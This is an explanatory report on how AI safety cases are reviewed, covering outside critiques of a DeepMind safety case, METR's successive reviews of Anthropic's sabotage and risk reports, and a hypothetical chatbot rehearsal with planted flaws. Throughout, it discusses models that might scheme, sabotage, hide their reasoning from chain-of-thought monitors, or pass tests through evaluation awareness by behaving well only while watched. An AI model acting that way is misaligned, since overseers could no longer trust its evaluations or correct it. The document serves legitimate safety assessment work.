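Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern, so the reviewers did not count the eleven as separate pieces of evidence. The chatbot company's 995 successes would likewise be much weaker evidence if 900 of its 1,000 test conversations were rewordings of one another. The reviewers found "moderate" support for the claims that the model lacked stealth and situational awareness on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak" support for the claims that it lacked them in real use.

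They also doubted that such tests could ever be enough. In other industries, the makers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of about one in a billion. A developer would need about three billion realistic tests without a failure to show this by testing alone, at the usual 95 percent confidence.

DeepMind's argument relies on the claim that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' counter-examples include a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it installed faulty code. The CrowdStrike case does contradict the claim as written, but Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both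 cases were also accidents, so they are weak evidence about what a model would need to cause harm on purpose.

The reviewers called DeepMind's tests thoughtful, praised the decision to publish them, and found the argument unusually explicit for a public justification of a model release. They listed 20 objections to the argument's logic and noted that DeepMind had already raised ten of them. They complained that, for those ten, DeepMind neither measured the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

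### What a lay panel might have noticed

The judgments in this table are inferences, because no lay panel took part in the review and the reviewers did not sort their findings by the expertise each finding required.

| Gap | Would a lay panel have noticed? |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | Probably |
| "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google | Probably |
| Nobody says what decision the document supports | Probably |
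| The headline claims more than the text argues | Possibly, with the two side by side |
| Nine of eleven tests are much alike | Possibly, if someone described them in plain words |
| The cited research does not support the claim | Unlikely without reading the research |
| There is no hazard log or target for reducing risk | Unlikely without knowing what other industries require |
| Testing alone cannot establish such a low risk | Unlikely without some statistics |

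A juror stranded at an airport in July 2024 might even have thought of the CrowdStrike outage.

The reviewers' first readings partly support this division. Their initial notes, once pooled, already contained many of the problems they later analysed. But the reviewers with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering spotted more, and all six had studied the method the week before, so lay people would probably miss some of the easier gaps too.

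The reviewers had a few doubts on first reading that they never fully analyzed. One was that the safety case covered whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. A team that moves quickly from open reading to a structured checklist can lose good objections that do not fit the checklist.

### How they would run the next review

The reviewers recommend that developers state what decision a safety case supports, what system and setting it covers, which parts are weakest, and what evidence would overturn it. Where possible, outsiders should be able to run tests themselves and inspect records of how the model behaved. If a developer has to keep some evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

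Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before they read the developer's or hear their teammates'. Wayne Brazil, the former magistrate judge, gives mock judges much the same advice.

Closer exchange with DeepMind could also have saved time. The reviewers spent much of their effort reconstructing what was missing, including how the system might cause harm and how serious that harm would be. If they had talked directly with the company, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing analysis. A single round of criticism, with no reply, took them four person-months, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may not want to wait for several rounds.

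### Why authors miss their own mistakes

Stephen Barrett, who led the DeepMind review, had already written about this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the writers are trying to show that a system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. That makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says research has shown that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

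This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an engineer at the chatbot company believes the product is safe and writes the test conversations. The engineer may think first of users who state their distress plainly, whom the chatbot handles well, and leave out users who only hint at it. The count of 995 would be accurate, but it would be little evidence of how the chatbot handles users who hint.

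According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), authors may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. DeepMind's staff presumably knew which teams would use the model, so "internal deployment" may have seemed clear to them.

A well-presented safety case can hide such gaps from readers as well. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, gives an example from a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. The plan's safety case offered four reasons to believe that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one was relevant. The other three were that parts of the training had been specified, which does not show that those parts were good. On a diagram, four reasons make a claim look better supported than one does, even when three of them are irrelevant.

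*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that 12 of 19 practitioners had used counter-arguments to test a safety case. But it warns that people writing a safety case can turn ordinary claims into objections and then answer them, so a long list of answered objections might raise confidence artificially.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, twice asks, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety case?" The slides from this talk don't give an explicit answer, but they stress that a safety case should show that its authors understand the system, and they cite a British nuclear safety principle to that effect. This suggests that Bloomfield preferred a clumsy document whose authors had clearly grappled with the hazards to a neat one whose authors had not.

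The chatbot company could present the 995 successes in a clean diagram, or it could describe each of the five failures, admit that no test conversation came from a teenager, and leave two questions open. Mock jurors could easily prefer the first version, but a board deciding whether to release the product would learn more from the second.

Barrett and colleagues' remedy is to have people argue against the safety case. Its authors first hold sessions to attack their own argument, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on it then look for more objections, and outsiders do the same after them. The authors revise the argument after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare them to a defence lawyer, whose bias does no harm because the prosecutor is biased the other way.

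The comparison to a trial is useful but too hopeful, because a prosecutor can compel witnesses to testify, while the outside reviewers had to rely mostly on what DeepMind chose to publish. The two sides' opposite biases cancel out only if both sides have the evidence they need and someone neutral decides between them.

### How many flaws reviewers find

We have little experimental evidence on how well people detect faults in safety arguments. Published safety arguments with recorded objections, the usual material for studying this, are also scarce. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications for them and ended up with six, including some its own team had written.

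Greenwell and colleagues had two reviewers independently read three real safety cases, two on air traffic and one on a Swiss site for radioactive waste. They then agreed on which of their criticisms were valid.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different flaws in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

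The reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 flaws. The study was not designed to measure agreement, and in the aircraft-spacing case Reviewer A stopped marking a recurring error, while Reviewer B marked it every time. But excluding that type of error lowers agreement further. Reviewer A found ten other flaws in that safety case, Reviewer B found three, and none matched.

If either reviewer had worked alone, about 40 percent of the known flaws would have gone unnoticed. Nobody knows how many other flaws both missed. To measure that, a researcher would have to plant flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find.

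Bloomfield has tried to estimate how many flaws reviewers miss with a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If a second catch contains few tagged fish, the lake must hold many more. With two reviewers, the estimated total is the number of flaws one found times the number the other found, divided by the number both found. In the European airspace case this gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 flaws, six more than the reviewers found between them. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to spot and that the reviewers work independently. If both miss the same difficult flaws, the true number is higher than the estimate.

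Instead of human reviewers, Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro each look for objections to the claims in an engineering report. The overall list had 40 objections, from which he estimated that about 70 existed. He called this estimate "not meaningful", partly because models trained on similar data are not independent. The models found the general type of objection that Bloomfield considered most important, but not the specific objection. He also warned that the search was somewhat addictive and could displace actual thinking.

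Other research on language models has had mixed results. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated objections to two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers scored each part of an objection on whether it was specific and reasonable. These scores can show whether the objections are usable, but not how many serious ones the AI missed. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tested detection directly by inserting faulty logic into research papers, and the AI reviewers of the time did not detect it. Newer models may well do better, and results from research papers may not apply to safety cases.

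### Which objection to answer first

A thorough review can produce more objections than a team can investigate before a release. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that attack the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the biggest changes to the system. They rank the rest with a formula:

score = (probability + impact) ÷ effort

Probability is the chance that the objection is right. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team refuted the objection. Effort is how much work it would take to settle the objection. All three run from 0 to 1, and a team can weight each one differently.

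One example concerns a plan to take an AI system offline quickly if it makes new kinds of cyberattack possible. One objection to the plan is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. This objection has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, for a score of 1.38. Another objection is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. It has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, for a score of 0.85. The team would therefore investigate the objection about unnoticed attacks first.

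With equal weights, the formula can favour trivial objections. Suppose someone objects that the chatbot test included no teenagers, with a probability of 0.7, an impact of 0.3 and an effort of 0.8. That objection scores 1.25. Another objection, that a few answers were graded wrongly, has values of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1 and scores 9.1. A team with dozens of small objections like the second might never address the missing teenagers, unless it treated their absence as a flaw in the logic. Multiplying probability by impact instead of adding them would reverse the order, with scores of about 0.26 and 0.09. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to check how much the weights affect the ranking.

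### Putting a number on confidence

An executive who has to approve a release will want to know how confident to be in the safety case. One method is to estimate the probability that each part of the argument holds and multiply the results. The chatbot company's argument has four parts, one of which is that the test conversations resemble real ones. If the company is 90 percent sure of each part, its confidence in the whole is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A more cautious method adds up the four 10 percent doubts, which leaves 60 percent confidence.

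These figures are easy to confuse with the test result. The chatbot handled 99.5 percent of the test conversations correctly, but the company is only 66 percent confident that this is safe enough.

High confidence is very hard to reach this way. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts. To be 95 percent confident in the whole, a developer would need to be about 99.3 percent confident in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A full safety case has many more parts. The method also assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument needs all of them, so a more thorough safety case can score worse because it states more of its assumptions.

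Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried having a language model, GPT-4o mini, play a panel of 50 experts in 40 roles. Each simulated expert gave an estimate, saw a summary of the others' answers, and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. But a well-calibrated forecaster may still not be very useful. If 35 percent of the events happen, someone who answers "35 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help us tell which events are more likely.

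The panel then judged eight objections to a safety case about cyberattacks. It put seven of them between 62 and 73 percent. It put the eighth, that AI models might scheme, at 19 percent, but a developer may not want to rely on a model's judgment of that objection. The estimates changed little over ten runs, but simulated experts can share a bias, just as simulated jurors can. The researchers could also check the forecasting questions against definite answers, but an objection such as "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" may never have one.

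Barrett and colleagues suggest giving executives a one-page picture that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among experts, and the numerical confidence, so that they don't rely on a single percentage. The evaluator would also sign a statement describing the doubts they explored and the evidence that could prove them wrong. For a board, knowing what could prove the evaluator wrong is probably more useful than the percentage.

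Barrett and colleagues also recommend stating risks as failure rates, because people may take more risks when they hear the success rate. The chatbot company would tell its board that 5 in 1,000 test conversations failed, not that 995 succeeded. Giving both numbers seems fairer, since wording chosen to make people cautious is still meant to influence them. Barrett and colleagues would test such messages in randomised trials and focus groups, and would keep the messages' designers out of the feedback sessions.

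### The case for writing one anyway

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" on developers and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system, so the safety case can change what they build. They think Greenblatt's criticism does apply to AI developers who test a finished model and then write an argument for releasing it.

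The DeepMind review gives the defenders some support. DeepMind had set out its argument step by step, so the reviewers could point to the step that relied on ordinary supervision and ask for evidence, which they could not have done with a bare table of test scores. The two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence said that the ratings were not directly useful, but that the exercise had made them look at the evidence from different angles. Barrett and colleagues similarly think that estimating confidence can improve a safety case even when the final number is unreliable.

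These are the impressions of people who work on safety cases, and they mostly concern what reviewers learned. The benefit to the public depends on whether the developer then changes its system or plans. That benefit may also disappear if a language model writes the argument, raises the objections and answers them, because the document could improve without anyone at the company understanding the system better.

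Criticism can also discourage developers from publishing. The reviewers worried that their paper might do this, since DeepMind had exposed itself to criticism by being more open than most. They recommended naming the company, not individual employees, as the author of any safety case that supports a release. This would make criticism less personal and clarify who is responsible for the decision.

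## Anthropic's practice risk report and METR's reviews

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in five rounds. It agreed every time that the risk was low or very low. But in May 2026 it found that the evidence in one section did not support the conclusion, and in October it called a later report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's questions sometimes led to new evidence, and one exposed a mistake in what Anthropic had told it. More often, Anthropic improved the wording or reasoning, and in later rounds METR repeated the objections that called for new experiments.

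### A practice run

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on aims of their own and contribute to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or tampering with the training data of its successors. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They considered it low because Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

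Two Anthropic researchers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it from outside. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received an unredacted draft on August 20 and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. DeepMind's outside reviewers, by contrast, had spent much of their time reconstructing what the company had left out.

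METR began by asking Anthropic to confirm each assumption its assessment would depend on, using an "assurance checklist". Several assumptions concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's monitors check this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for revealing such intentions, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning instead of behaving better.

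Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published an account of how it had dealt with the problem in three models.

In this case the evidence changed because an outsider's question led someone to check an answer the company had already given. Similarly, an outsider might ask the chatbot company whether it had also used any of its 1,000 test conversations in training. If the company said no from memory and then found that it had used 300 of them, the 995 successes would be much weaker evidence.

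METR had limited means of checking Anthropic's answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one before publishing. That employee's account matched the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without ever writing them down. METR also thought Anthropic had underrated "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which could let it pass by behaving well only during tests.

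Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercise led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and supported changes to training meant to keep models' reasoning honest and readable. They did not accept every criticism. They thought they could have settled some disagreements with more time, but they published without waiting for agreement.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic sent METR its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on February 11, 2026. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and returned a draft review on February 25. Anthropic had revised the report by March 3, and METR published a review of each version.

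The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, lists in an appendix nine issues that METR removed after the revision, two of them significant. Seven of the nine concerned the reasoning. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic did not clearly say what a model would need to be able to do to commit sabotage. A company can fix that kind of problem in six days, which is seldom enough time to design and run a new experiment.

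Some of Anthropic's private answers did contain new facts. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. METR downgraded a significant objection to a minor one after it saw more of the results and heard how people had checked them, even though the scan had failed on 4 percent of the environments.

Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes.

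Two major objections remained after the revision. METR still thought that evaluation awareness weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's aims, and it saw little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. It had raised evaluation awareness in 2025, when it also recommended better ways to establish such a limit in future. It now marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the tests. Anthropic had also dropped the pilot report's useful, explicit assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it.

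METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

This reassurance depended on how thoroughly anyone had looked for incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests to find the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material to share with METR then discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

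This incident happened in a misconfigured test, so it did not contradict METR's statement, which was about public use. But when METR made the statement, apparently neither METR nor Anthropic knew what an early version of the same model had done two months before. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The review was useful before the reviewers had read anything, because Anthropic had to organize its records for them.

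### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

METR's next review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development (R&D) and so posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe that way. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none believed it met this threshold.

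METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why this was weak evidence. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could have reported the same result, even though that risk would have been alarming.

Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, which could have pushed the results in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to decide whether the model belonged at a higher risk level, and in one table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Trial consultants hide the sponsor's identity from mock jurors to avoid this kind of cue.

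METR objected to the argument as well as the survey. Ruling out full automation of research would not rule out the danger that AI could speed it up dramatically. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. A developer deciding whether to release a new model does not yet have evidence from public use.

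On April 27 METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for changes it expected. The second version dropped two objections:

- One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR expected it to correct this.
- The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, and the report had left the word out. METR expected Anthropic to put it back.

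Both corrections made the report more accurate, but neither added any information about Opus 4.6. METR had classed the miscount as a significant issue, so a change of wording reduced its count for the section from five significant issues to four. The remaining four included the 50 percent option and the missing argument about partial automation. A developer that measures progress by counting resolved objections could therefore badly overestimate how much its case has improved.

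The miscount also shows why a second look is worthwhile. METR itself wrote in its March review that all five employees changed their answers, and it learned otherwise only when it returned to the survey for the later review.

METR published both versions of its review and recommended that readers use the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. It had done the same in March. Publishing the first version lets outsiders see which weaknesses the developer had missed before it got help.

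### A larger report and a harsher review

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed, a point METR had been making since 2025. Admitting this is better than overlooking it, but it does not show how often the models recognise a test.

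METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR called the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the private version of the report, without the extra evidence it had obtained in earlier rounds. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

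Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in the review but not in its conclusions. The October review came two months after the report was made public, so it was closer to a final assessment than to a rehearsal.

In 2025, METR had also discounted some of its own worries because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. Each new model weakens this argument. If Anthropic's safeguards and tests do not improve as quickly as its models, the same objections could eventually change METR's conclusion.

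In November, METR reviewed automated research again, with much better access. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's "early warning" threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, a possibility it had said was missing from the argument in May.

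Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone cannot show that.

### One report for two audiences

Anthropic writes a private version of each risk report, which METR reads, and publishes a version with parts removed. In 2025 METR thought the cuts were small and reasonable. It found five in the Opus 4.6 report and thought publishing those passages would not have helped the public much.

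By the August 2026 report, the two audiences were getting noticeably different accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told them about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

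The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily assume the factor was 1.3 or 1.5. The chatbot company would do something similar if it told the public that fewer than 1 percent of conversations went wrong, but told its reviewers that the rate might be 0.97 percent and could be higher.

In the October review, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

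In the November assessment, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. The conflict is hard to avoid, because the best evidence that a company has sped up its research will often show competitors how it did so.

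METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that the people who saw it found ambiguous.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued against this kind of arrangement in September. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was giving a personal view. Cotra thinks outsiders should be able to read the evidence and form their own opinions, trusting evaluators only not to lie. Publishing the evidence would also help people judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The November assessment still fell well short of this ideal, and METR said so at the top of the document.

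Having two versions also limits what a developer can learn from the rehearsal, because METR's reaction to the private version does not show how the public will react to the published one. If a plaintiff's lawyer later obtained the private version, as Kaley's lawyers obtained Meta's emails, jurors could read "not yet by a factor of 2" next to the admission that it might be more. The developer could test that comparison on mock jurors before publishing anything.

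### How independent the audience was

METR's access and Anthropic's control over what it could publish varied between rounds.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Private drafts, written answers, interviews | Check for confidential information |
| March 2026 | Private report, answers to questions | Redaction and veto |
| May 2026 | Private supplement, answers to questions | Redaction and veto |
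| October 2026 | Private report only | Redaction and veto |
| November 2026 | Private report, extensive internal data | Redaction |

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to the Japanese press report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR had said in March that it wanted to move away from veto rights.

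Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

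Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop a release. The public was already using Opus 4.6 when METR called the evidence about it inadequate. The record on independence is better than Gyges suggests. In May, Anthropic could have vetoed a review which found that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion, but it let METR publish the review without redactions. This shows only that Anthropic tolerates criticism of its arguments. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in every round, so nobody yet knows what either would do if METR concluded that the risk was high.

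Repeated review by one group has another drawback. In March, METR advised Anthropic to set aside some alignment tests and never use them to adjust its models, because a test loses value once a developer starts working towards it. Reviews may lose value in the same way. After five rounds, Anthropic's staff have a good idea of what METR will object to and can write the next report accordingly. The report will be better if they respond by measuring evaluation awareness, but if they only learn which phrases to avoid, METR will have fewer complaints without the evidence being any stronger. A reviewer new to the reports may notice this more easily.

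## How a developer could rehearse a safety case

The chatbot company in this example is invented, as are its two rehearsals, their budgets and their results. In one rehearsal, three panels of mock jurors hear both sides of a lawsuit over a user's death. In the other, six outside experts spend six weeks on the company's full safety file, which contains ten planted flaws. The experts find six, which suggests that about eight real flaws remain unknown, though the number could easily be two or thirty. US law would usually let the company withhold the rehearsals from the lawyers for the user's family, but not the defects they reveal. What the company commits to before the rehearsals largely determines whether it ends up with a safer chatbot or only a better presentation.

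### Two audiences

In a hypothetical case, a 17-year-old dies by suicide after a chatbot intended for adults misses the hints of distress in his conversation. His parents sue the company for negligence and wrongful death, and a regulator asks for its safety evidence. That evidence is mainly that the chatbot succeeded in 995 of 1,000 test conversations. Real families have brought similar claims. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI.

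For the trial, consultants recruit 36 local adults and divide them into three panels of 12. The recruiters mention suicide at the start so that people can decline. Both sides present their cases in one day. The jurors fill in private questionnaires, then deliberate with the instructions the judge is likely to give and the full verdict form, including punitive damages.

To play the regulator, the company hires a psychiatrist who treats adolescents, a statistician, two engineers who have written safety cases in other industries, a specialist in testing AI models, and a former official. They receive the safety case, all 1,000 conversations, user complaints, and staff messages about the test. They can demand more data or test the chatbot themselves, and the company has five working days to comply or refuse in writing. After reading the replies, they ask a second round of questions.

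### An opponent with a reason to win

An outside law firm argues the family's side. It gets the same $150,000 budget as the defence and an engineer who can read the test code. It can also search the company's internal messages, because the Meta trial showed how much a jury may hear about documents the defence would rather leave out.

The firm earns a bonus of $15,000 for each lay panel that finds for the family. That bonus alone would reward an emotional presentation more than a careful reading of the evidence, so the company adds $10,000 for every serious flaw the firm finds in the safety case. A neutral referee decides which flaws are real and serious. The company also agrees not to hire the firm for any other work for two years, so that the firm isn't tempted to go easy on the company to win more work.

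The firm soon finds a message in which an engineer wrote that none of the test conversations sounded like a teenager. Two panels find for the family and one for the company. Three panels are too few to forecast the real verdict, but 11 of the 36 jurors ask in their questionnaires whether any of the test conversations imitated someone under 18, and none of the conversations did.

### Ten planted flaws

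Before the experts start, someone outside the safety team plants ten flaws in the experts' copy of the file and keeps a sealed list of them. The opposing lawyers and the jurors work from the unaltered version. The company must remove the planted flaws before sending the file to the regulator, because deliberate false statements could harm it more than the real flaws.

In 1972, Mills developed this technique of planting errors to estimate how many errors a computer program contains, according to Aurigemma and Panko's *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). If reviewers find 60 percent of the planted errors, they have perhaps found 60 percent of the real ones too.

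| Type of planted flaw | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A number is wrong | 3 | 3 |
| The evidence does not support the claim | 3 | 2 |
| Important information is missing | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

The experts also find 12 real flaws. The estimate is then

real flaws in all = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

so about eight remain unknown. With only ten planted flaws, this is very rough. The experts' true chance of finding a planted flaw could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, which would leave between 2 and 34 real flaws unknown.

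The estimate also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder. Aurigemma and Panko report that people tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and that the method has worked for easy errors but not for difficult ones. If the experts find only 30 percent of the real flaws, there are 40 in total and 28 are still unknown. To make its planted flaws more realistic, the company copies them from mistakes reviewers found in other safety cases, such as counting near-identical tests as separate evidence.

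The company learns more from the breakdown by type than from the total. Suppose 4 of the 12 real flaws are wrong numbers, 5 are unsupported claims, and 3 are omissions. Estimating each type separately gives totals of 4, 7.5 and 12, or about 24 flaws in all. Most of the flaws still unknown would then be omissions. The samples are tiny, but they give the company a good reason to send the experts back with a list of everything a complete file should contain.

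Other reviewers have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. Most of the systems cost less than a dollar per paper, so the company could run several over its file before paying experts. But the best system made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check how many were false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms by including a copy of each paper with no planted errors. A real safety case has flaws of its own, so the referee would still have to check each objection.

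Finding six out of ten flaws is much better than most individual reviewers do. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, and short training courses barely helped. If six such reviewers worked independently and every flaw were equally easy to spot, together they would find about 87 percent of the flaws. The company's experts found 60 percent, perhaps because they tended to miss the same ones.

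A low count can also mean that reviewers stopped early. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer of a BMJ paper with planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the journal wanted. The company therefore pays its experts to keep looking after they find a fatal flaw.

The company also has its experts judge how it chose and graded the conversations before they learn that 995 passed, because knowing the result could affect their judgement. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers each read one of two versions of a medical paper that differed only in how they described the main finding. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference than in the one where it worked.

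Even a perfect count of the flaws would not show how dangerous the chatbot is. Twenty flaws in the file could all be minor, while one missing group of users could hide a serious danger. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where the number of remaining defects differs from the chance that a user encounters one.

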